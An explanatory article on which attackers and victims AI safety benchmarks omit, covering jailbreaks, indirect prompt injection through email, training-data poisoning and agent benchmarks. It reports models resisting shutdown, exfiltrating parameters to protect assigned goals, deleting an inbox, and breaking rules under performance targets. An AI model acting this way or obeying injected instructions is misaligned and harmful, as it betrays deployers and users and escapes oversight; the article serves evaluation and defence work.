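# Which threat models AI safety evaluations leave out

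## Threat models and the parties to an AI system

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system causes harm, or how easily someone can make it do so. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and companies look at the results when deciding what to buy. Most of the systems tested run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and respond in ordinary language. Many now work as agents, meaning the model can act through tools such as email, a browser or a command line. A common kind of evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method that lets people compare systems.

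Every safety evaluation is based on a threat model, a term from computer security. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, defines it as a description of the attackers who might try to subvert a system, their capabilities and their objective. A test counts only the failures its threat model covers, so a system can score well and still fail badly against someone its testers never considered.

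For AI systems it helps to break the threat model into five questions:

- Who acts?
- With what aim?
- Through which channel?
- Over how many exchanges?
- Who gets hurt?

Rescorla's definition covers the actor, the aim and, under capabilities, the channel. A separate question about the number of exchanges is needed because people hold conversations with language models. A single-turn test consists of one message and one reply, while a multi-turn test runs over many exchanges, in which each new message can build on the last reply. A question about the victim is also needed because the person a system hurts is often not the person giving it orders.

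### An assistant that reads the company's email

Suppose a company connects an AI assistant to its mailbox. Employees ask it to summarise emails, and it can send replies. The employees are the users, and the company is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system into service and gives it access to data and tools.

Rescorla describes how such an agent works. A program around the model sends it the employee's request and a list of available tools. To use a tool, such as one that opens a message, the model produces specially structured text that names the tool. The program runs the tool and returns the result to the model without notifying the employee, and this repeats until the model has an answer. The model receives the employee's request and the contents of the emails as a single stream of text. Markers separate the parts, but they do not reliably stop the model from treating an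 email as an instruction.

In one threat model for this assistant, a stranger who wants the company's invoices hides an instruction to forward them in an email. The stranger needs only one message and never converses with the assistant. The attack harms the company and its customers. In another threat model, a dishonest employee uses the chat window to get help with a fraudulent letter. This exchange may run to twenty messages, and the victims are people outside the company.

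At least six parties could cause harm through the assistant.

| Party | What the party controls | Possible harm through the assistant | Who gets hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The requests | An employee gets it to write fraudulent letters | Bystanders |
| Deployer's insider | Its standing instructions and permissions | An administrator has it copy confidential mail to a private address | Deployer, users |
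| Third-party sender | The text of incoming email | A stranger's message makes it forward invoices | Deployer, users |
| Software supplier | A plug-in or other component | A calendar plug-in passes on the data it handles | Deployer, users |
| Developer | The model's training, often its hosting too | The developer misuses the mail that the model processes | Deployer, users |
| The model itself | Every tool the deployer has granted | It deletes or sends messages against everyone's wishes | Any of them |

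These parties differ mainly in their access. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST (2025), sorts attackers by what they control: the prompts they can submit, the documents and web pages a model will read, part of its training data, or its internal parameters. People with the same position and access form an attacker class, so every stranger who can email the company belongs to the same one. Some outsiders influence the assistant long before the company buys it, by publishing text that a developer later collects for training. Rescorla cites an experiment by Souly and colleagues in which 250 planted examples were enough for this kind of attack to succeed.

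Few companies build the whole system themselves, so suppliers are also parties to it. According to NIST, researchers have found that hidden behaviour planted in a supplier's model can persist after the customer trains it further, and even after additional safety training. Insiders are easy to overlook. Rescorla lists five kinds of mutually suspicious actor around an AI system (model providers, sources of training data, customers, external data and external systems) but does not list the deployer's own staff separately. NIST's diagram of how a developer builds and releases a model lists "Insider Threats" under "Not Shown".

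The case for listing the model as a party comes from tests in which no human asks for the harmful act. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) sets up conflicts between pursuing a goal and avoiding harm. Some goals concern the model's own continuation, from avoiding ten minutes offline to avoiding permanent replacement, while others concern an institution's objective or other people's welfare. The harmful actions include sending a proprietary model's parameters to an unauthorised outsider. These tests justify a row in the table, but because the dilemmas are constructed, they don't show how often a company's assistant would misbehave in an ordinary week of handling email.

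The victims fall into fewer groups: users, the deployer, and bystanders, who never dealt with the system. A customer who receives a fraudulent letter from the assistant is a bystander. Rescorla gives a similar case from medicine, in which a clinic uses software to record and transcribe visits. The transcription company receives the patient's private words, but only the clinic has a relationship with the company.

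### Harm without an attacker

The email assistant can do damage even if nobody is malicious. Rescorla separates safety problems, in which every party uses the system more or less as intended, from security problems, in which at least one party is malicious. In one of his safety examples, an agent tried to delete all the messages of a Meta employee who worked on AI safety. In others, chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves or reinforced a user's delusions over long interactions. A developer can also expose private data unwillingly, as when a court ordered OpenAI to disclose more than 20 million chat logs in litigation with the *New York Times*.

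The two kinds of problem can be hard to tell apart in practice. Models sometimes refuse innocent requests, and an employee who is refused may try again with a plea about losing their job. This is a mild attempt to get round a safeguard, perhaps without knowing it exists. A threat model limited to attackers does not clearly cover this employee, and it excludes the user in distress entirely. From here on, "threat model" also covers accidents and users at risk. In such cases, the answer to "who acts?" may be "the model, following an ordinary request", and "with what aim?" may have no answer.

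### Jailbreak and indirect prompt injection

Most of the testing literature covers two attacks, and the email assistant is exposed to both. A jailbreak is a user's message that gets a model to produce what it is trained to refuse. For example, the dishonest employee asks for a fraudulent letter, the assistant declines, and the employee rewords the request, perhaps as a scene in a novel, until the assistant complies. In NIST's terms, the attacker is the system's primary user.

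In indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in content that the system reads, and the system follows them. Suppose an honest employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, and the assistant obeys an instruction in one of the messages to forward certain emails to an outside address. NIST gives this example and another in which a malicious email makes the assistant send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list. It notes that the primary user is in many cases the victim. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of this pattern that pairs a harmless task with an attacker's instruction in, for instance, the user's inbox.

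Misuse and prompt injection require different safeguards. A request for a fraudulent letter is objectionable whoever makes it, so a developer can train the model to refuse it. "Forward the March invoices to this address" is a legitimate instruction when the head of accounts types it. The same sentence is an attack when an outsider injects it, and the model receives text from both sources in one stream. A record of refusing harmful requests is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist injection. The two skills overlap somewhat because, as NIST notes, attackers can reuse jailbreak techniques inside an injected instruction.

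Deployers can also limit what a hijacked assistant can do, for example by preventing it from sending mail outside the company. Rescorla regards this type of defence as partial at best. It can block the forwarding of invoices, but it doesn't stop a supplier from hiding a request that the assistant describe the supplier's bid favourably. That attack requires no tool and succeeds if an employee believes the assistant's summary.

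### How a prompt-based test works

A safety benchmark usually consists of a list of harmful requests, a model's replies, a judge, and an attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's aim. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) is a current and unusually well-documented example. MLCommons is a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks.

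Its list began as roughly 12,000 prompts. The team ran them on 12 models and kept those that drew an unsafe answer from at least two. It then ranked the remaining prompts by how many models had answered safely, and two reviewers picked 24 for each of 11 hazard categories, such as violent crime, privacy, and suicide and self-harm, for a total of 264. Eight models with publicly downloadable parameters received each prompt both as written and in versions transformed by known jailbreak techniques. The reported results cover eleven of these attacks. Every test was single-turn, with no earlier conversation.

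An automated judge, itself made of language models, then scored each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it treated the hazardous behaviour as acceptable and on whether it gave material help. In most categories a 2 on either scale made the reply a violation. The success rate is a simple fraction:

attack success rate = violating replies under attack ÷ all replies evaluated under attack

Overall, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for transformed ones. Each model receives a grade, from "Excellent" to "Poor", based mostly on how its share of unsafe replies compares with a fixed reference model's.

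*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats such a percentage as an estimate of a probability that has a definite meaning only relative to a threat model, M = (s, D, C). Here s is the true criterion of success, which assigns 1 or 0 to a reply given the original request; D is the distribution of harmful requests that the attacker might make; and C covers the conditions, including the attacker's resources and information. For a single attempt per request, the percentage estimates the probability that s = 1 when a request is drawn from D and the attack takes place under C. The benchmark's list of requests stands in for D and its judge for s, and either can be a poor substitute.

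The judge can swing the result almost from one end of the scale to the other. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested attacks that put a request into a language with little training data. Judging by keywords gave a mean success rate of 96.0%; a language model with scoring instructions from an earlier benchmark gave 2.7%. The number of attempts matters as well. When they drew 100 replies to each request, with no jailbreak at all, even the model judge put the success rate at 50%. (Asking 100 times is still not a multi-turn attack, because each attempt starts afresh.)

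When Maple and colleagues compared the MLCommons judge with human labels on 859 replies, it passed 16.4% of the violating replies and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The second error rate cannot have held in the main run, which used different replies, because the judge would then have flagged at least 37.9% of replies even from a flawless model, and the overall figures are far lower. The judge's accuracy therefore probably varies a good deal with the replies it grades. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise and put more trust in the relative grades.

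The list was chosen to be useful for testing, and its mix of topics may not match what people ask. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a model that refuses 90% of requests in each of two categories looks equally safe in both, but the expected frequency of harmful content can differ by an order of magnitude because users raise one topic far more often than the other.

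This kind of test represents only one of the six parties in the table, the user, and chiefly as an adversary who types a single message. The company could submit all 264 prompts to its email assistant and learn something about what a dishonest employee might extract from it. The test includes no incoming mail, so it leaves out the third-party sender. No one edits the standing instructions or swaps a plug-in, and the model has no tools to misuse. The suicide and self-harm category addresses a topic that concerns users at risk, but one prompt and one reply cannot reproduce months of conversation.

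### Exclusions that readers can and cannot see

No single test could cover every party, so an evaluation can reasonably leave some out as long as readers can tell which. Maple and colleagues state plainly that they exclude multi-turn attacks, images, agents with tools, tampering with training data or model parameters, and anything that needs privileged access. They also hold that a benchmark meant to support procurement or release decisions must say why each attack and hazard is included or excluded, and what remains uncovered.

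Other exclusions go unstated, often because the designers never framed them as choices. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that studies tend to go straight from a loose notion of "safety" to prompts, judges and success rates, and that in most jailbreak studies safety is synonymous with refusing harmful prompts. This definition excludes every harm that involves no harmful prompt. If an assistant forwards the invoices on instructions in a stranger's email, it has not failed to refuse any prompt on the study's list, and the study may never state that it excludes such attackers.

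Benchmark designers also state some exclusions that readers of the score forget. Solanke (2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks in *AISafetyBenchExplorer* and finds the same metric names attached to different judges and different threat models. For example, some entries under attack success count every successful jailbreak, while others measure how much a defence reduces vulnerability. He adds that people choosing benchmarks rarely read the methodological appendices and go by reputation and headline numbers. This is plausible, but he offers it as an observation and did not base it on a study of readers. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a perspective paper, similarly argues that people take results that are valid for a narrow setting as evidence of broader safety, and that scores become de facto justifications for deployment.

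Such forgetting is likely given who reads evaluation reports. NIST's January 2026 notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, includes business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the expected readers, and cautions that automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". A buyer can fit a grade of "Very Good" for jailbreak resistance on a purchasing form much more easily than a page of scope conditions. Benchmark developers are poorly placed to correct a misreading. In the interviews behind *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), they often had no feedback on how others used their safety benchmarks, and they reported not using published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations.

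## What surveys of safety benchmarks show about their assumptions

Maple and colleagues list what their jailbreak benchmark leaves out, but a single paper can't show which omissions are common. Two reviews from 2026 give broader evidence. One describes how each of 210 safety benchmarks of all kinds works, and the other does the same for 40 benchmarks for agents.

### A review of 210 benchmarks

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, first posted in January 2026, is the larger review. The reviewers searched preprints and major conferences on machine learning, language processing and fairness for English-language papers that introduce a safety benchmark. They coded the papers in batches until they stopped finding new patterns, after about 160 benchmarks, and continued to 210 to confirm this. The sample is large, but it is neither random nor complete. It is also broad, because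 the reviewers count any effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety work. It includes tests for social bias, privacy leaks and jailbreaks, as well as some agent benchmarks.

The reviewers sorted the benchmarks into four groups by how well people already understand the failures they test. Of the 210, 170 test documented failures with triggers fixed in advance, such as a standard list of jailbreak prompts ("known knowns"). Another 33 search for new examples of a failure that the designers expected, for instance by generating jailbreaks automatically ("known unknowns"). Five address problems that researchers in other fields have documented but safety testers tend to overlook ("unknown knowns"). One of these, studied in ethics research, is harm that falls more heavily on vulnerable people. The remaining two look for failures that nobody predicted ("unknown unknowns").

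About four in five benchmarks check for failures that someone had already listed. This proportion reveals little about which attackers the designers expect. AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, InjecAgent, both test instructions planted by a third party, yet the reviewers put AgentDojo among the known unknowns and InjecAgent among the known knowns. Many of the 170 benchmarks involve no attacker at all. One bias question describes a slim patient and an obese one and asks which has had healthy habits recently. A biased answer could harm people to whom the stereotype applies, even if the user means no harm.

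Jailbreak and refusal tests in particular assume a malicious user, because the harmful request in them comes from the user. The figure of 170 is therefore not a count of benchmarks that make this assumption.

Some of the review's other counts are more relevant to threat models. Of the 210 benchmarks, 143 (68%) test only isolated single-turn exchanges. The review defined single-turn narrowly, as one question and one answer with no added context or repeated trials, so the other 67 do not all test long conversations. For example, the definition excludes the widely used jailbreak benchmarks HarmBench and JailbreakBench. The share of benchmarks that never test a real conversation is therefore probably higher than 68%.

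Only 72 benchmarks (34%) explicitly state which risks they don't cover. Many of the others received a partial mark, so fewer than two thirds omit this information entirely. Still, a buyer will often have to work out the exclusions from the description of the method.

The scoring also usually leaves out who gets hurt and how badly. The reviewers found that 166 benchmarks, or 79%, rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, so a reply that embarrasses the user can count the same as one that helps somebody injure a stranger. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels by citing earlier research, industry standards or usage policies.

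A benchmark can cover many topics and still have a narrow threat model. AIR 2024 bases its list of risks on eight government regulations and 16 company policies, and the reviewers praise it for documenting how its coverage compares with earlier work. Yet each test sends one message to an isolated model, and the main score is the share of replies that are refusals.

Designers who use written prompts don't have to assume a malicious user and can instead represent a user at risk. To demonstrate this, the reviewers built a small benchmark around American teenagers with mental-health problems. Some messages disclose a problem directly, while others hint at it, present it as role-play or reveal it over several turns. A language model graded the replies on a scale of therapeutic skills, and its grades exactly matched an expert's on 77% of 30 sampled items. The reviewers estimate that 4.2% of American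 teenagers' ChatGPT conversations about self-injury without suicidal intent receive replies with too little empathy or understanding. They projected this figure from test messages, survey data and assumptions about usage, without observing actual conversations.

### Forty benchmarks for agents

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ask more directly where the danger comes from. They collected 40 benchmarks, published between April 2023 and March 2026, that test how agents behave when they can use tools, run code or otherwise act on their surroundings. They coded each benchmark on six features:

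- the source of the pressure towards unsafe behaviour
- the realism of the environment
- the powers that the agent has
- the scoring method
- the level of judgement, from a single action to a general disposition
- the treatment of usefulness alongside safety

The first feature comes closest to the question "who acts?", and the results look very different from what one would expect of chat tests.

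| Source of pressure | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content in the agent's environment, such as emails, web pages, tool results or stored memory | 13 | AgentDojo: instructions planted in data that the agent reads |
| Other agents | 9 | BAD-ACTS: a compromised agent manipulates the rest of its group |
| The structure of the task | 8 | ODCV-Bench: performance targets reward breaking the rules |
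| The model's own tendencies | 6 | Shutdown Resistance: the model may interfere with being switched off |
| A user who asks for harm | 4 | AgentHarm: requests for fraud, cybercrime and other harmful tasks |

Planted content is the main source of pressure in 13 benchmarks, more than three times as many as have a malicious user in that role. Six of the 13 deal mainly with attacks on an agent's memory or on the documents it consults, rather than with instructions hidden in email. In one of these, PoisonedRAG, attackers succeeded in 91 to 99% of cases by adding five texts to a database of millions, without having to talk to the agent.

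The eight structural benchmarks show that researchers can also test for harm without an attacker. OpenAgentSafety gives agents real tools in an isolated environment, and harmless requests still led to unsafe behaviour in 50 to 86% of the tasks where safety was at stake. In one condition of ODCV-Bench, nobody instructs the agent to do wrong, and the only pressure to do so comes from a performance target. Some models behaved worse in this condition than when they were explicitly told to achieve the outcome.

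Even so, the agent benchmarks leave out some of the parties described earlier. None of the five sources of pressure is a dishonest administrator at the deployer. The "insider" in BAD-ACTS is a compromised agent, and no member of staff edits the system's standing instructions. The benchmarks also give little coverage to software suppliers. Li and colleagues place supply-chain attacks in a broad category of environmental risks, but the three benchmarks mainly devoted to that category test robots in simulated households. MCP-SafetyBench partly fills this gap by testing attacks through a common protocol that connects agents to outside tools, including attacks from the servers that provide those tools.

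The settings are also quite artificial. In 34 of the 40 benchmarks, the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment with real or imitation tools. Of the other six, four use containers, which let the agent run real software in isolation; one has a language model imitate the tools; and one supposedly uses live systems. In 26 of the 40, the agent gets a fixed, limited set of tools, so it may score well partly because it has little power to do damage. Twenty-four, including some of those 26, do not measure usefulness, so an agent that refused every task would do very well.

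Li and colleagues argue that realistic settings yield higher rates of unsafe behaviour, comparing rates of 50 to 86% in OpenAgentSafety with 23.9% in ToolEmu, where a language model simulates the tools. This comparison is weak evidence because the two benchmarks use different tasks, and the ToolEmu figure is the failure rate of the safest agent tested, while the OpenAgentSafety figure is a range. Measuring how much realism matters would require running the same agents on the same tasks in both settings.

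None of the 40 benchmarks measures how an agent's safety degrades over extended use. AgentLAB comes fairly close. Its 644 security tests measure whether attacks that unfold over a long task succeed, but not whether an agent becomes less careful after weeks of ordinary work. Measuring that would require following the agent across many sessions, and Li and colleagues suggest at least ten.

An agent can lose an instruction during a long task without any attacker being involved. When the task exceeds the amount of text the model can take in at once, the surrounding software may replace earlier text with a summary. If the summary omits an instruction such as "confirm before acting", the agent continues without it. Li and colleagues cite a user's account from February 2026 of an agent that deleted an inbox despite that instruction. A test with one short exchange cannot reproduce this failure because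 it never reaches the text limit.

### Whether benchmarks ignore third parties

Whether safety benchmarks ignore third parties depends on the date and the type of test. Li and colleagues list only two agent benchmarks from 2023, ToolEmu and a set of text adventures called MACHIAVELLI, and both ignore third parties because the pressure comes from the task. Agent research since then has included them. Of the 13 benchmarks on planted content, five date from 2024, six from 2025 and two from early 2026. Over the same period, researchers published four agent benchmarks that centre on a malicious user, three of them in 2024.

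The complaint still applies to jailbreak tests of chat models. The MLCommons benchmark came out in October 2026, more than two years after AgentDojo, and it covers only attacks by a user.

For agents, Li and colleagues see almost the opposite imbalance. They think the field focuses too much on pressure from outside the model and from other agents, and too little on what the model might do by itself. Only six benchmarks directly address the model's own tendencies, all from 2025 or 2026.

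Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reviewed 66 studies of agent security published from 2022 to 2026. For each threat, they recorded the part of the system affected, the boundary the attack crosses, the security property it violates and the kind of agent researchers had tried it on. They looked more closely at 22 red-teaming studies that had released code, data or other materials, and at 11 benchmarks. Most of this evidence concerns attacks through prompts, memory and tools. Threats that involve people's interactions with agents or develop over a long period receive less attention.

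The two reviews of agents agree about extended use but seem to disagree about systems made up of several agents. Nine of Li and colleagues' 40 benchmarks test such systems, making them the second-largest group, whereas Baek and colleagues found mostly single-agent tests. Different selection rules may explain much of the disagreement. Baek and colleagues required each of their 22 studies to carry out a concrete attack and publish materials, while Li and colleagues did not require an outside attack. Baek and colleagues also left out ordinary jailbreaks of chat models, so their sample cannot show whether the field as a whole concentrates on malicious users. They say the gaps they found in these studies may not hold for all research.

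### The MLCommons benchmark up close

Counts of this kind reduce each benchmark to a few labels, but a threat model also affects the details of a test. For example, Maple and colleagues restrict the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark to attacks in which "the attacker controls only the input prompt".

The overall rate of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for disguised ones, but the change varied widely between models. For the three smaller models, the average rise was about 21 percentage points. Three of the five larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe replies to the disguised requests than to the plain ones. The results don't show whether these three recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand the altered text, or gave replies that the automated judge misread.

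Maple and colleagues chose their eight downloadable models largely by recent popularity in a public model library. They left out closed commercial models, partly to keep control of the test prompts and partly because some providers' terms may forbid adversarial testing. A company that plans to buy a closed assistant will therefore find no results for it. The researchers also expect a complete product with extra safeguards to resist attacks better than a bare model.

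The results by hazard show why it matters to distinguish attackers from users at risk. For violent crime, plain requests drew unsafe replies only 1.56% of the time, and jailbreaks raised this to 16.67%. For suicide and self-harm, the rate was 14.06% for plain requests and 16.05% with jailbreaks. A person in distress has no reason to use a jailbreak, so the plain-request rate is the relevant one for them, and the small increase under jailbreaks is not evidence that they are safe. However, the 14.06% does not estimate how often distressed users get bad answers, because the team had screened its prompts for ones that draw unsafe replies.

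The malicious-user assumption also determined which hazards the team included. MLCommons has a twelfth category, specialised advice, which covers medical, legal, financial and electoral questions. Its rules allow a full answer as long as the model warns that it is not a professional and may make mistakes. Maple and colleagues dropped the category because someone who uses a jailbreak is already disregarding such warnings. That makes sense for an attacker. But the likely victim of bad medical advice is a user who trusts the answer, and this person disappears from the test along with the category. (MLCommons does have a separate safety benchmark that includes it.)

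Eight assumptions recur in safety tests, and the MLCommons benchmark clearly illustrates seven of them. The right-hand column draws on Maple and colleagues' description.

| Assumption | Who is left out | How it appears in the MLCommons benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | Third parties who plant instructions; users at risk | The attacker writes the prompt and controls nothing else |
| Intent stated openly | Users who conceal a harmful purpose behind an innocent request | Reviewers preferred short, direct requests with a clear harmful aim; jailbreaks then disguise these requests |
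| One turn | Users who wear down safeguards gradually; distressed users in long conversations | Each test has one prompt and one reply |
| Text only | Users and third parties who put instructions in images | The scope excludes image inputs and outputs |
| English | Users and attackers who write in other languages | Unconfirmed: the scope statement names no language |
| No tools | Third parties who hijack an agent's actions; deployers and bystanders harmed by those actions | The scope excludes agents and other systems that use tools |
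| No memory | Anyone who plants content that affects a later session | Every exchange starts afresh |
| No insider | Administrators and suppliers with privileged access | The attacker cannot see or change the system's instructions or parameters |

The second row needs a qualification, because half of the comparison uses disguised requests, so the test includes some concealment. But every disguised request begins as an openly harmful one. A fraudster who asks for "a friendly reminder about an unpaid invoice" may never write anything openly harmful enough to be on the original list.

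The language row is the least certain. The scoring rules mention a foreign language alongside ciphers and other ways of obscuring a reply, which suggests that the designers had a default language in mind. But *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* lists some tests in other languages, including KoBBQ, a Korean bias test, and FrenchToxicityPrompts. For agents, Li and colleagues found that definitions of harm are overwhelmingly Western and English-centred, and that no benchmark systematically examines how judgements of safety vary between languages.

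### Limits of counting benchmarks

Thirteen benchmarks cover content planted by outsiders and four cover malicious users, but these counts don't measure how much risk each threat poses. Li and colleagues point out that nobody has validated the benchmark results against records of real incidents. The larger review includes a proposal to weight failure rates by how often people raise each topic, but neither review weights its own counts by how common or serious an attack is.

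Researchers may also favour some attackers because they are easy to test. In Li and colleagues' coding, 12 of the 13 benchmarks on planted content rely on fixed rules for scoring, such as checking whether the agent carried out the attacker's instruction. All four benchmarks on malicious users need a person or a language model to judge at least some of the results. Fixed rules are cheaper and more reliable, which may have attracted researchers to planted content, whatever its share of real attacks.

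Each benchmark also counts once, regardless of its size or influence. ODCV-Bench, with 40 scenarios, counts as much as Agent-SafetyBench, with 2,000 test cases. A benchmark that guides release decisions at several companies would count as much as one that only its authors use. Both reviews work from published research, so they don't show what developers test in private.

The coding can be wrong. In the larger review, one author coded each benchmark and a second checked the result, which is less demanding than having two people code it independently. The reviewers describe their counts as "indicative trends rather than precise measurements". For the agent benchmarks, the first author assigned the risk categories and three language models checked them for mistakes. The models suggested no changes to 99.1% of the 450 entries. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this figure probably overstates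 reliability, because the models could see the existing answers. The check covered the risk categories, but the counts of attackers come from a separate coding of six features.

Some labels are debatable. MobileSafetyBench is labeled a test of malicious users, although 50 of its 250 tasks involve instructions planted by a third party. MINJA is labeled a test of planted content, but its attacker is an ordinary user whose queries end up in the agent's memory. Moving MINJA to the malicious-user group would change the split from 13 against four to 12 against five, so planted content would still be more common. WASP, the only benchmark listed as live, runs in a controlled web environment, according to Maple and colleagues. If they are right, none of the 40 benchmarks tests agents on live systems.

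## How a missing attacker changes a deployment decision

If a benchmark leaves out some attackers, whether that matters for a particular system depends on how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. A company that knows all three can work out when relying on the benchmark would lead it to the wrong deployment decision.

### Expected harm with more than one attacker

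For each attacker class, multiply the number of attempts in a period by the success rate and by the average loss per success. Then add up the classes:

expected harm = Σ (attempts × success rate × loss per success), summed over attacker classes

A test that leaves out a class of attacker produces no success rate for that class. Anyone who decides whether to deploy based on the test result alone is treating the risk from that class as zero, even though nobody has found that its attacks fail.

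In this invented example, a company is choosing between models A and B for its email assistant. Each month users make 10,000 attempts to misuse the assistant, and each success causes 1 unit of harm. Third parties make 2,000 attempts to hijack it through incoming mail, and each success causes 20 units of harm because it leaks confidential documents.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of user attacks | 2% | 5% |
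| Success rate of third-party attacks | 10% | 2% |
| Monthly harm from users | 10,000 × 0.02 × 1 = 200 | 10,000 × 0.05 × 1 = 500 |
| Monthly harm from third parties | 2,000 × 0.10 × 20 = 4,000 | 2,000 × 0.02 × 20 = 800 |
| Total | 4,200 | 1,300 |

A jailbreak test measures only attacks by users, so the company compares a harm of 200 for A with 500 for B and picks A. If it also counted the attacks that the test leaves out, it would pick B, which does less than a third as much total harm as A.

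B would still be the better choice if third parties made far fewer than the assumed 2,000 attempts a month. With n attempts a month, the expected harm is 200 + 2n for A and 500 + 0.4n for B. The two are equal at n = 187.5, so B is better from 188 attempts a month, less than a tenth of the number assumed.

It makes sense to report the user and third-party terms separately, because they are not equally certain. The user success rates might come from thousands of scored replies, while the company may have little idea how many hostile emails it receives or how much loss a leak would cause. Adding a guessed 4,000 to a measured 200 gives a total that is mostly guesswork. The third-party term is still worth including because it could be large. Before anyone tests for injection, the third-party success rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, so on the assumed volume and loss, the result for model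 A is 200 plus something between 0 and 40,000. A rough estimate of attack volume can be enough to decide, since the company only has to judge whether it faces more than about 188 such attacks a month.

The formula also treats the number of attempts as fixed, whereas real attackers repeat what works. Its average loss can hide a rare disaster.

The success rate must also refer to the same unit as the attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and its rival 31%. The first method drew 392 replies to each request and passed the most promising one to the judge, while the rival drew only one. If one reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 is harmful is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. That 98% applies to a whole batch of 392 replies, so multiplying it by the number of messages would vastly overstate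 the harm.

### Four ways the decision goes wrong

Suppose the company will release an assistant only if its expected harm is below 1,000 units a month. Both models pass the user-only test, with 200 units for A and 500 for B. Their full totals are 4,200 and 1,300, so if the company applied its limit to those totals, it would release neither model without further safeguards.

The user-only test can also rank models wrongly without passing one that should fail. With 300 third-party attacks a month, A's total would be 800 and B's 620. Both models should pass, but the test would still rank A above B.

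The omission also affects how the company spends its safeguards budget. Suppose it has already chosen A and can afford one measure, which halves either the user success rate or the third-party success rate. Halving the user rate prevents 100 units of harm a month, while halving the third-party rate prevents 2,000. On the user-only test, the first measure cuts the score from 200 to 100 and the second changes nothing, so the company is likely to buy the first, even though it prevents less harm.

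Developers can make a similar mistake in training. If B's developer trains it until user attacks succeed only 1% of the time, its measured harm falls from 500 to 100. But each percentage point of third-party success adds 400 units of harm, so a rise from 2% to 3% would cancel that reduction. Experiments would be needed to show whether training for one kind of resistance weakens another. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* treats the general danger as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

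### Weighting failures by how common a request is

Real numbers of attempts are hard to find. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* takes them from chat logs and proposes weighting each failure rate by how often people raise the topic:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real exchanges on that topic

This corresponds to the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate for one attacker class, the user, without accounting for loss. The refusal rates come from *AIR-Bench 2024*, a benchmark based on regulations. The shares come from *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), which collected about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their chats published. They are the proportions that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged in each category.

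The reviewers' summary table applies the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, but two of the four results are wrong. The last three columns below give expected unrefused exchanges per 1,000.

| Topic | Share of exchanges | Refusal rate in the summary table | Printed result | Recomputed | Recomputed with the appendix's refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 97.8% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
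| Hate | 0.14% | 95.1% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Violence | 0.79% | 80.6% | 11.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 84.8% | 1.2 | 9.0 | 11.5 |

The printed figure for violence is impossible. Only 7.9 exchanges in 1,000 concern violence, so even a model that refused nothing could not reach 11.5. Someone probably swapped two rows. The appendix, which covers 20 models, gives Haiku a refusal rate of 84.8% for violence and 80.6% for sexual content, the reverse of the summary table. With the appendix's rates, the formula yields 1.2 for violence and 11.5 for sexual content, which are the printed results with their labels swapped. The last column is therefore probably correct, and it makes sexual content the most frequent failure instead of violence.

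The reviewers' main point still holds after the correction. Haiku's failure rate is about nine times as high for sexual content as for self-harm, but the expected frequency is about a thousand times as high.

To estimate harm as well as frequency, the reviewers add severity in a second formula: failure rate × prevalence × severity. As an illustration, they estimate the yearly copyright liability of a platform with 1,000 daily users. They combine a 0.6% failure rate, a 1% prevalence of jailbreak attempts, a 0.2% chance that an infringement leads to a legal claim, and typical damages of about $31,600, and get roughly $10,000 a year. Some inputs are very rough. The 1%, for instance, covers all jailbreak attempts, because no figure exists for those about copyright.

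The chat logs have problems too. Zhao and colleagues hosted their service on a site popular with software developers, and they warn that its anonymity may have attracted more toxic requests. A moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in their log but only 3.08% in a sample from another large log. A second tool often disagreed with the first, and only 3.73% of messages were flagged by both. A few people can also account for many of the jailbreak attempts. The most common jailbreak prompt appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users.

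The logs don't help estimate the risk from third parties. They record what people typed into a chat window, and a stranger who plants instructions in an email never types anything there. A user might paste in a web page that contains such instructions, but a filter for sexual or violent content wouldn't normally flag a request to forward invoices. Weights from chat logs therefore leave the third-party term at zero, however carefully researchers estimate the user term. The company would need records of its incoming mail and of what the assistant did in response to estimate the third-party term.

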